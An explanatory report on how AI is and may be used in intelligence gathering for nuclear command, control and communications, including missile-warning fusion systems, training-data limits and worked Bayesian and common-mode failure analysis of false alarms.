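# AI in intelligence gathering for nuclear command systems: benefits, new vulnerabilities and the case for limits

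## Nuclear command systems and the intelligence they depend on

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of people, procedures and equipment through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond, and direct their nuclear forces. It depends on intelligence from satellites that detect rocket exhaust, radars that track objects through space, intercepted messages, photographs of missile bases, and analysts' reports on all of these. Armed forces are now using artificial intelligence (AI) to help collect and interpret this material. How much this matters depends on where in the system the software is used and how long people have to question its output.

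### The structure of NC3

Most public knowledge of NC3 concerns the United States, where only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement to do so. American doctrine separates that authority from the systems that support it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes command and control as the president's exercise of authority and NC3 as the means of carrying it out.

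The Pentagon assigns five functions to the system, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, set out:

- Situation monitoring: gathering and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces and world events, from sensors, field commanders, classified intelligence and open sources.
- Planning: preparing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons and other forces.
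- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: putting a decision into effect, including a decision to stop, while preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Intelligence enters the command system through situation monitoring. The same assessment of the enemy then shapes the plans officers write in peacetime and the advice a president hears in a crisis. At such times, Cortino and Murphy observe, the five functions become hard to separate.

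A nuclear command system must ensure that a launch order from the president always gets through, and that a weapon never goes off by accident or without that order. Engineers have met the second requirement with locks, codes and two-person rules, but none of these helps if a president gives a valid order because of a false picture of events. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) rates the American safeguards against unauthorised launch as strong, but finds that preventing a launch based on miscalculation still rests on human judgement. The quality of the intelligence matters so much because that judgement depends on it.

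The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the physical system consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a 2015 finding by Congress's auditors that most of them also serve ordinary military operations. For example, the hardened satellites that link command posts to the nuclear forces also carry messages for conventional forces, and some missile-warning radars are also part of the country's missile defences.

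Successive governments added these pieces as threats changed. A line of Arctic radar stations, completed in 1957, watched for Soviet bombers. Radars for detecting ballistic missiles followed in the early 1960s and gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Infrared satellites were added in the 1970s. The last large upgrade was in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034, and this rebuilding is the military's main opportunity to add new software.

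Other nuclear powers have built different systems. Russia, like the United States, still runs a large system inherited from the Cold War, but its leaders may have less time to respond to an attack. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, estimated that Russian radars would give seven or eight minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles, a quarter to a third of what American leaders would get. China has a simpler and newer system and is working towards the ability to fire back before incoming warheads land. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) relays reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under bodies chaired by their prime ministers.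 Both concentrate their command hubs near the capital, and Saltini and colleagues note that this raises the worry that one failure could disable the whole system.

### One suspected launch, minute by minute

Much of the American launch procedure is secret, so public accounts are reconstructed from interviews, manuals and experience. The most detailed is by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), he assumed a Russian missile attack and counted the minutes from its launch.

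About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket exhaust. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, giving the satellite a bright target throughout. It sends its data to ground stations, where computers process the signal and pass the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Software calculates each missile's path, its likely impact area and the time remaining, and checks the readings against preset thresholds.

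By minute four, duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. Blair lists three levels of confidence: none, medium and high. In a Cold War-era description in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director questions sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opens a conference call, and the same procedure routinely follows foreign missile launches.

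If the grade is medium or high, the president joins the conference between minutes four and nine. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that advisers normally try to confirm what the sensors show first, then more senior people join, and the president joins last. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably call the president at once. By minute ten, the head of Strategic Command has described the threat and the possible responses.

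Ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen, once they have climbed into view. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, then track them in mid-flight, and computers revise the predicted targets. The radars provide the second source for what the American military calls dual phenomenology, the principle that two independent sources, relying on different physical effects, should confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect radio waves reflected off solid objects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might therefore cause a false alarm from a satellite, but it would not show up on radar.

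In Blair's timeline, the president hears of the attack and the options for answering it before the radars have detected anything. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under such pressure might order a launch without waiting for them. Saltini and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems agree. Blair may be describing an informal first notice, and Saltini and colleagues a formal attack assessment, but the public record does not show whether this is so.

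The president deliberates from minute ten to minute seventeen. Once the president wants to discuss strikes, the emergency conference becomes a nuclear decision conference, which the Pentagon command centre manages. Other senior officials may be on the line, although some have failed to connect in time in exercises and real events. By Blair's account, they only listen unless the president asks for their views. An order given at minute seventeen reaches the missile crews by minute twenty. Land-based missiles leave their silos from minute twenty-two, and nobody can recall them after launch. The first Russian warheads arrive at about minute twenty-seven.

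Estimates of how much of this half hour the president would have to decide vary. Blair's figures leave about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service, in a brief on launch authority, reports estimates of less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. Missiles fired from submarines near the American coast could arrive in half the time, leaving less time for every step.

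All these figures assume that the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. A president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive the attack and bombers can take off early in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service records a long argument over whether the American system nonetheless pushes presidents towards launching quickly. The dispute matters for judging AI because software that saves two minutes is far more useful to a government that plans to launch on warning than to one that would ride out the first strike.

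### Early warning and strategic warning

Blair's clock measures early warning, which is the detection of missiles already in flight. Early warning relies on a few specialised sources, namely infrared satellites, long-range radars and sensors that register nuclear explosions. They are used only to determine whether something has launched and where it is going.

Strategic warning concerns signs, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons or submarines putting to sea in unusual numbers. The evidence comes from photographic and radar satellites, intercepted communications, human sources, news and social media, and reports from commanders in the field. Much of it passes through networks not built for nuclear purposes. Shanahan stresses that many sensors and systems outside NC3 feed into it or could do so, and points out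 that leaders may have days or weeks, not only minutes, to weigh a nuclear decision. Saltini and colleagues also include launch detection under "strategic warning". The two are worth keeping separate because a mistaken assessment of an adversary's intentions can stand for weeks before anyone has reason to doubt it, whereas a false launch report is checked against radar within minutes.

Background intelligence affects how officials interpret warning data. Warning sensors cannot distinguish nuclear from conventional warheads, or reliably predict where a hypersonic glider, a weapon that manoeuvres after leaving its rocket, will land. People fill these gaps with what they already believe about the adversary. Knight-Boyle finds that officials would be more likely to notify the president if other intelligence supported the sensor report, especially if the country were already in a crisis. The Congressional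 Research Service cites some analysts who argue that, in ordinary times, a president would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That argument depends on the background intelligence being sound. If everyone already believes an attack is coming because of a mistaken assessment, the duty team will interpret a doubtful signal with that in mind.

### Three kinds of software under one name

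The term "AI" covers several kinds of software, the oldest of which follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. For example, a program raises an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and moves like a rocket. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that missile-warning systems identify launches this way and pass the results to human operators for validation. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it. However, events that the programmers did not foresee can trigger false alerts if they happen to meet the rules' conditions.

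Engineers build a trained classifier from examples instead of writing rules of this sort by hand. They show it many satellite images, for example, some with missile launchers and some without, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. It can then label images it has never seen, usually with a score. Classifiers work well on images, speech, and acoustic or electronic signatures, where nobody could write out the rules in full. But engineers often cannot explain why a classifier gave a particular answer, and its reliability depends on how well the examples match real conditions. There are no real examples of a large nuclear missile attack, only simulations and tests.

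Large language models, the newest kind, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise reports, translate an intercept, answer an analyst's questions or draft the assessment. Unlike a classifier, which returns a label, a language model returns fluent prose that may mix sound inference with invention. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that such models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. They have improved a great deal since. He was also concerned that text a model drafted for some unrelated purpose can enter nuclear planning with nothing to show where it came from, and that concern holds however good the models become.

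Distinguishing the three resolves part of an apparent contradiction. Mishra and Reiner write that AI has been integral to nuclear systems for decades, while Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. Both can be right if Shanahan means the newer kinds. Saltini and colleagues do disagree with him about those, because they think it highly likely that work to bring in the latest AI has already begun. They infer this from official statements and from AI companies' partnerships with nuclear weapons laboratories, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than seeing such a system in use. Shanahan does consider AI in neighbouring military and intelligence systems almost certain.

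### Attack surface and decision chain

New software also gives an adversary more to attack. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary could read, alter, block or mislead it. At a ground station that receives data from a warning satellite, an adversary could jam the radio link, break into the station's network, tamper with a software update or bribe a technician. If the station installs a trained classifier, the adversary could also target the examples from which the classifier learned. The older American equipment had a small attack surface in one respect, because it had no connection to the internet. Knight-Boyle expects the attack surface to grow as modern replacements arrive.

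The effect of an attack or accident at any of those points depends on the nuclear decision chain, the steps that lead from warning and assessment, through options and advice, to an order to use or withhold nuclear weapons. Suppose a satellite photographs empty shelters at a missile base. An analyst concludes that the launchers have dispersed for war, and a briefer reports this to Strategic Command. Its commander presents several responses, including a strike, and the president decides to hold fire and put bombers on alert. No missile has been launched, and the warning satellites have detected nothing. If a classifier picked that photograph out of thousands, the president may never learn that it did. Shanahan sees this danger wherever AI is used in the systems around NC3.

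## What AI adds at each stage of intelligence work

Intelligence work has five stages. Planners choose where to look, people or software detect objects and events in the data that comes back, fusion software combines the sources, analysts interpret the combined picture, and networks distribute the result. The American armed forces have fielded AI, tried it or asked industry for it at each stage. Most of the public evidence that AI helps comes from air defence, not missile warning, and consists of statements by the officers and officials responsible for the systems.

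### Choosing where to look

Infrared warning satellites watch for launches continuously, so planners don't have to guess where to aim them. Photographic satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and listening posts each cover only a small area at a time, so planners have to ration them. AI therefore matters at this stage mainly for strategic warning.

A planning program takes in the questions commanders want answered, the satellites' orbits, the cloud forecast and a record of what earlier passes found. It estimates how much information each possible observation would add and how likely it is to succeed, then builds a schedule from the results. In a simpler version, called tipping and cueing, an alert from one sensor directs another. For example, if a radar satellite detects vehicles leaving a missile garrison, software schedules the next photographic pass over the nearby roads.

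The clearest public case involving Strategic Command is a December 2020 trial. Air University reports that NORAD and several American commands, including Strategic Command, held a digital table-top exercise with AI-generated early warnings of movements by major rivals. A second experiment in March 2021 included all the combatant commands. Such exercises can test whether commands can share an alert and act on it together, but not how often the alert would be right. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, later suggested that AI could automate data collection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

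A program that schedules satellite passes from past sightings sends satellites back to places where they have already found something. Those passes add more sightings of the same places to the record, so the program ranks them even higher. This helps an adversary who moves launchers somewhere new, so planners usually set aside some passes for places where they expect to find nothing.

### Detecting objects and events

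Automated target recognition software draws boxes on a photograph and gives each one a label, such as "mobile launcher", and a score. Analysts then check the boxes that score above a chosen level instead of searching the whole picture. The US Army uses this software. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, who said it had "really earned its place" and lifted a huge burden from analysts. Damchik gave no figures for error rates or hours saved.

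Infrared satellites used for missile warning also detect forest fires, gas flares, explosions and sunlight reflected off clouds. Software links successive detections of a hot spot into a track, and sometimes the track is not a missile. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to remove such false tracks. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the software separates probable missiles from other objects by how high and how fast they are flying and what shape they have. These measurements help distinguish a missile from a patch of sunlit cloud because a rocket under power has to climb and accelerate within limits set by physics.

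The project's outcome is unclear. Agahi, writing almost three years after the announcement, still treats its success as a possibility and gives no results. Judging whether it worked would require knowing what share of false tracks it removed and what share of real missiles it removed. The second matters more, since a filter that discards one real launch in a hundred might be tolerable for counting test flights but not for warning of an attack. This trade-off is worse than it looks because the events being detected are rare.

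AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, though Agahi presents this as a possible use rather than a current one. A close match would support a warning, but a poor match would prove little, because the missile could be a new type.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra says that early-warning components feeding into NC3 already use AI to identify and track threats. She does not say what kind of AI, and she and Reiner count hand-written rules as AI, so her statement does not show that the missile-warning chain uses any trained classifier today.

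AI can also check the sensors themselves. A model learns how a healthy sensor behaves, from its readings and from internal measurements such as temperature and voltage, and flags departures from that pattern. Operators could then recognise that a warning came from a broken sensor, which Agahi considers especially useful because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. The check would still miss a fault that produces believable data. The same technique can predict breakdowns. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the uses AI already has in NC3, but Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force spoke of it as something the service could do, at an officers' panel reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). It is one of the easier jobs to train a model for, because the equipment runs every day and parts fail often enough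 to provide examples.

### Fusing sources

Fusion software puts every sensor's reports on the same clock and map, works out which reports concern the same object, and calculates one position and speed for each object. In the calculation, more precise sensors get more weight. If two radars measure an aircraft's position independently, with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the error of the combined estimate is

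$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}}$$

Combining estimates from two radars with errors of 3 and 4 kilometres reduces the error to 2.4 kilometres. This works only if the two errors are unrelated. If both radars take their time from the same faulty clock, adding the second raises the software's calculated confidence without improving its accuracy.

Machine learning can help with the harder task of deciding which reports belong together. A small, slow aircraft may give each of four radars a return so faint that the radar's filter discards it as a bird or weather. Software that keeps the discarded returns can detect that all four lie along one path at a steady speed.

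NORAD built a system called Pathfinder to use data of this kind. The command had previously filtered only 2 percent of its available radar data, according to GovernmentCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission With Rapid Distribution of Data*, which cites General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander. Aranake quotes VanHerck giving the same figure for all the data the military collects, so it is probably a rough estimate. Pathfinder combines raw radar data with data from commercial and government systems and shows operators one picture of the airspace. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) reports that it could draw on more than 300 sensors and was already in use in NORAD's regional sectors. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, helped produce the prototype in a little over a year.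 The Air Force then gave the software company Kinetica a five-year contract for the underlying database, worth up to $100 million, according to Janes' *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*.

In the best-known test, NORAD fed Pathfinder recorded data from the day in 2015 when a man landed a gyrocopter, a one-person aircraft with a free-spinning rotor, in the centre of Washington. No single system had picked it up at the time, but VanHerck told an Air Force conference that it was easy to detect with Pathfinder. Defense Daily also reports a claim, made in a paper by VanHerck's predecessor and a serving NORAD general, that Pathfinder had tracked very small drones previously thought to be beyond the system's capability.

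The replay shows that the traces were in the data and that fusion could recover them, but the people running it knew there was an aircraft to find. In daily use, the software must also avoid flagging flocks of birds that fly in a line, and NORAD's commanders gave no false-alarm rate. The only published gain is in time. Air Force Times quotes Mike Brown, then DIU's director, as saying that operators have about 12 minutes to decide if they believe an attack is coming over North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that". Brown did not say how many minutes it saved or how the saving was measured.

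Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an improvement to the early-warning systems that detect incoming nuclear weapons. Reports from the time describe a narrower system that provides a picture of the airspace for finding aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. This is still relevant to nuclear warning because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear warheads. But Brown's 12 minutes are not the time a president would have to consider a ballistic missile attack, and nothing in these accounts shows that Pathfinder shortened that time.

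A newer system now does similar work. DefenseScoop (2024) describes it as a cloud-based command and control system that brings hundreds of air defence radar and data feeds into one interface, where operators develop courses of action for their leaders. NORAD's Western Air Defense Sector (WADS) tested the system in simulated and live missions and says that it uses AI and machine learning and replaces older command systems. It is unclear how much of Pathfinder survives in it. Even so, Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026) judge that NORAD still depends largely on technology designed to counter Cold War weapons.

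Ballistic missile warning has its own fusion system. US Space Command runs the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the whole. The Senate Armed Services Committee described this division in 2025 in written questions to Admiral Richard Correll, who has since taken over Strategic Command. The committee also asked about "non-traditional" sensors from outside the established warning network. Correll called adding them "mission critical" and cost-effective, because real-time data from more sources would make warnings more accurate. If they are added, missile warning will become more like Pathfinder, with more of its evidence coming from equipment not built for nuclear purposes.

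### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The most detailed public description of what the Pentagon wants from fusion is a Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) request to industry, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with replies due by 24 September 2026. The unit asked for AI software to turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated understanding of space and missile threats. It said existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, track emerging threats and keep descriptions of enemy weapons current.

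The software must take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports, find connections among them, and assign events to particular actors, platforms or patterns. DIU suggests several methods, including computer vision and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things ("this launcher belongs to that brigade"). The software would also update its models of how enemy weapons perform as new data arrives, and DIU hopes it will predict how threats will behave.

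Data must appear on a screen within five seconds of arriving, and the goal is two. The normal flow is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, around 200 times as much. DIU would favour products that have already kept the delay under two seconds during such bursts. This preference is sensible because data is likely to surge in a crisis, when a slow or failed display would do the most harm.

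Each alert would carry a confidence score, and the software must show its reasoning and data sources. The alerts must support three workflows. With an analyst in the loop, a person has to act before an alert has any effect. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to another machine. DIU asks for the connections the software needs to drive both automated command and control and operator displays.

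The delay targets suggest that the system is meant for missile defence. Three seconds make little difference to a president with several minutes to decide, but a great deal of difference when aiming an interceptor at an incoming warhead. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) likewise treats the project as missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly when to fire scarce interceptors. DIU's request does not mention nuclear command, but it covers missile threats, satellite and radar data and classified reports, all of which matter to nuclear warning. It also requires the product to work with other government data pipelines and command systems, so an assessment made to guide an interceptor could reach people who are judging whether a nuclear attack has begun.

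No award was publicly known by early December 2026, so the engine remains a request. There are no performance figures, although DIU says it would favour vendors that can show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition.

### Interpreting the picture

A fused track shows where an object is and how fast it is moving. Interpretation means trying to work out what the movement means, for instance whether launchers have left their garrison for a routine exercise or for war. Analysts draw on the current picture, earlier movements, intercepted messages, diplomatic reporting and the news.

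In intelligence work, language models are most useful for reading reports. An analyst asks a question, a search program retrieves relevant passages from an archive, and the model writes an answer or a summary from them. Some of its likely errors are hard to notice. If three reports all repeat one informant's story, the model may present them as three confirmations. It may also drop a source's "possibly" when it shortens a paragraph to a sentence. A reader can catch both errors by checking the original reports, but this takes up much of the time the summary saved.

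Damchik praised target recognition, but in November 2026 he said that automated analysis "doesn't exist today" in the intelligence community and that the technology's promoters had repeatedly overpromised it. He accepted that AI speeds up research and data searches, but by his account it does not replace analysts' judgement. He offered no test results, and models are improving quickly enough that his assessment could soon be out of date.

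Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a real threat. This applies more to a classifier than to a language model, which can read that a country has announced a missile test and connect the announcement with the launch. But some of the most important context never enters an archive. A telephone call between two leaders an hour earlier could change the meaning of the sensor data, and a model with no record of the call would assess the launch without taking it into account.

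### Distributing the result

At the last stage, software selects the recipients, format and route for a finished alert or assessment. Better distribution was one of Pathfinder's practical improvements. NORAD's sectors had previously passed much of their data by telephone, but operators in different places can now look at the same picture.

Most further automation is still being planned. In a separate request, DIU is seeking a "data fabric" for the US Space Force, a common software layer that would let systems in all 13 of the service's mission units exchange data directly. DIU says operators now have to coordinate between systems by hand, which slows decisions. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

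Air Force officers have described a related use for messages going the other way, from the president to the forces. At the panel TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said a future system should use AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order. He said signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and no human operator could pick the safest route. He also warned that AI is only as good as the data it receives and that corrupted data may show no sign of corruption, so he wanted to keep a person in the loop.

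### What Strategic Command wants

Strategic Command's public statements concentrate on speed and access to data. In the *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton said the command was developing AI-enabled, human-led decision-support tools for complex situations with little time. He wanted machines to take over manual data entry and do more to analyze and display information. He also asked the agencies that own data to treat it as an asset of the whole government. He said that incompatible formats and slow security approvals were holding the command back, and that leaders might get contradictory information without common, trusted data.

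Cotton was more specific a month later, in remarks that TWZ quotes. He wanted AI to help the command produce intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) material and track the status of its own forces more efficiently. He also wanted to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Strategic Command has not published a measured result for that goal.

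In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, the command says AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and asks for more data scientists. It also promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Mishra and Reiner contrast this openness with the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, which did not directly mention AI.

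In the same speech, Cotton also warned that research was needed into cascading effects between AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making. His own request for shared data could lead to such indirect integration, since pooled data can bring labels from other organisations' classifiers into Strategic Command's analysis.

### China, Russia and other nuclear powers

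Very little is publicly known about how China and Russia use AI in nuclear intelligence. Mishra, in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview, says there is little understanding of how adversaries are integrating it. Cotton said that America's rivals were advancing in AI and that the United States was ahead of them, but he offered no evidence about their warning systems. The Pentagon's reports of fast Chinese launch alerts are not proof that China uses AI for warning, since software with fixed rules could also produce an alert within minutes.

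Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, has a better documented use of AI, though only in conventional war. Its Gospel system processes battlefield data to recommend tactical actions, according to Mishra and Reiner. This shows that a nuclear-armed state trusts AI with intelligence for conventional combat, but outsiders can't infer anything from it about Israel's nuclear forces. For most of the other nuclear-armed states, outsiders can't tell whether a reported system is in use, experimental or merely claimed.

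### Training a model for an attack that has never happened

Because nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, developers must train their models on substitutes. Test flights show real missiles, but usually one or a few at a time, from known sites and often after an announcement. Space launches produce similar exhaust but follow different flight paths. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have added data from real missile attacks, mostly with shorter-range weapons. None of these shows what the sensors would record if hundreds of long-range missiles were launched together while the attacker jammed radars and blinded satellites.

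Simulation can make up for a shortage of attack data. Engineers specify how each missile burns and flies and how much noise the sensor adds, and the computer generates as many attacks as they want. DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data in favour of a Synthesis Engine proposal, and it requires documentation of how vendors produced their training and test data. But a simulation contains only what its designers knew or guessed. If they were wrong about an enemy missile, a model trained on their data learns the mistake, and testing it on more data from the same simulator will not reveal the error. Speakers at a symposium on strategic stability held by IGCC, a University of California research institute, warned that some training data for military decision-support systems is of questionable quality and could lead to escalatory decisions.

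If a classifier misses none of $n$ independent real launches in a test, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its true miss rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 launches without a miss, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 launches without a miss. These limits apply only to launches like the ones in the test. Developers know much more about false alarms on ordinary days, because warning satellites record fires, flares and reflections all the time.

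DIU wants a confidence score on every alert. A score of 90 percent is reliable if alerts with that score are right nine times in ten. Engineers can check this for trucks in photographs because they have many known cases. They have no known cases of a massed nuclear attack, so the score would depend on the assumption that a real attack resembles the simulations.

Training data is even scarcer for strategic warning. Test launches provide some examples of missile launches, but no government stages full preparations for nuclear war. Past crises are few, and most happened before today's sensors existed. A model can learn to recognize a mobile launcher from thousands of images, but it has almost no examples of what a country's forces do in the weeks before its leaders decide to use nuclear weapons.

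## False alarms and the value of independent sensors

Nuclear attacks are too rare to provide much training data. Their rarity also means that most of a sensor's alarms will be false, even if it is right about nearly every attack and nearly every quiet day, so any single alarm is hard to believe.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. Let $p$ be the prior, meaning the chance of an attack in a given period before anyone looks at the sensor. Let $d$ be the chance that the sensor raises an alarm if there is an attack, and $f$ the chance that it raises one if there isn't. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then

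$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms, true and false.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of an attack during an eight-hour shift is 1 in a million, and that the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm each shift. There would then be roughly a 1 in 900 chance of an attack each year and one false alarm about every nine years. Over 100 million shifts, there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real in 99 cases out of 10,099, or about 1 percent.

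Real systems have had false alarms more often than that. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counted six at NORAD between 1978 and 1980.

The alarm is informative because it raises the chance of an attack almost ten-thousandfold, but that chance was very low to begin with. If a crisis raises the prior probability to 1 in 10,000, the same alarm from the same sensor implies about a 50 percent chance of attack. A mistaken strategic warning sets this prior too high.

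### What a second sensor adds

Now add a second sensor with the same error rates. If the two are independent, a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, so the chance of both in the same shift is $f \times f$, or 1 in 100 million. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{two alarms})=\frac{p\,d^2}{p\,d^2+(1-p)\,f^2}$$

Over the same 100 million shifts, both sensors would detect 98 of the 100 attacks and would give a false alarm together only once. Two alarms therefore imply about a 99 percent chance of attack, compared with 1 percent for one alarm.

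The probabilistic argument for dual phenomenology is that false alarms from infrared satellites and from radars have different causes, so they should rarely coincide. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives another possible pairing, infrared satellites with sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but those sensors confirm an attack only after a warhead has gone off.

The American military applied the principle in a 2011 instruction on missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction after its partial release. Strategic Command measured warning coverage by how much of the threatened area infrared sensors and radars could each cover. It accepted that it could adjust the rate of "anomalous" reports but never eliminate them. For short-range missiles in regional wars, commanders tolerated more false reports for the sake of speed.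 Hayes notes that later orders may have replaced the instruction.

A second sensor can help expose a false detection, but it doesn't prevent people from misunderstanding a real rocket launch. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). An infrared satellite with a clear view would have correctly confirmed the launch. Such cases could become more common, since Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the American satellite-warning base in Colorado, and hundreds in a day of war.

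### When both sensors depend on the same software

The 99 percent figure holds only if the sensors are independent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two sources may share a systematic error unless analysts fully understand where the uncertainty in each comes from. For example, a satellite and a radar can be physically separate but send their data through the same computer program, and an error in that program can cause both channels to falsely report an attack.

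Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and the usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, the model divides each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from a shared cause and strikes every channel at once. The remainder, $1-\beta$, strikes each channel separately. Applied to false alarms, the chance that both channels give one in the same period is

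$$P(\text{both false})=\beta f+\left[(1-\beta)f\right]^2$$

If $\beta$ is 10 percent, one false alarm in ten comes from the shared processing layer. Each channel still gives 10,000 false alarms in 100 million shifts, but 1,000 of them now appear on both channels at once. About one more pair coincides by chance. Both sensors also detect 98 real attacks, so two alarms together now imply only about a 9 percent chance of attack.

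Now suppose AI in the processing layer cuts each channel's false alarms tenfold while $\beta$ stays at 10 percent. Shared false alarms fall to 100, and two alarms imply about a 50 percent chance of attack.

| Illustrative system | False alarms on both channels, per 100 million shifts | Attacks detected by both | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processing | 1 | 98 | 99% |
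| Shared processing, $\beta$ = 10% | 1,001 | 98 | 9% |
| Shared processing with AI, tenfold fewer false alarms | 100 | 98 | 50% |

In this example, the improved shared system is better than the old one but much worse than two ordinary sensors with separate processing. To get back to 99 percent with $\beta$ at 10 percent, the AI would have to cut false alarms about a thousandfold.

Testing one channel at a time would not reveal the problem. Suppose the AI learns to reject clouds, fires and other causes of false alarms that affect only one sensor, but does not remove the 1,000 shared errors. Each channel then gives about a tenth as many false alarms as before, and the developer can truthfully report a tenfold improvement. Yet two alarms together still imply only a 9 percent chance of attack, and officers who notice that false alarms have become rare may well trust the new system more.

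The example's 10 percent is at the top of the 1 to 10 percent range that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives for $\beta$ in sensors. An older checklist goes up to 30 percent. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute the model's dominance to its place in IEC 61508, but Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the standard's scores look arbitrary. At a $\beta$ of 1 percent, and with no improvement from AI, two alarms would imply about a 50 percent chance of attack, so even a small shared fraction greatly reduces the confidence that two alarms can justify.

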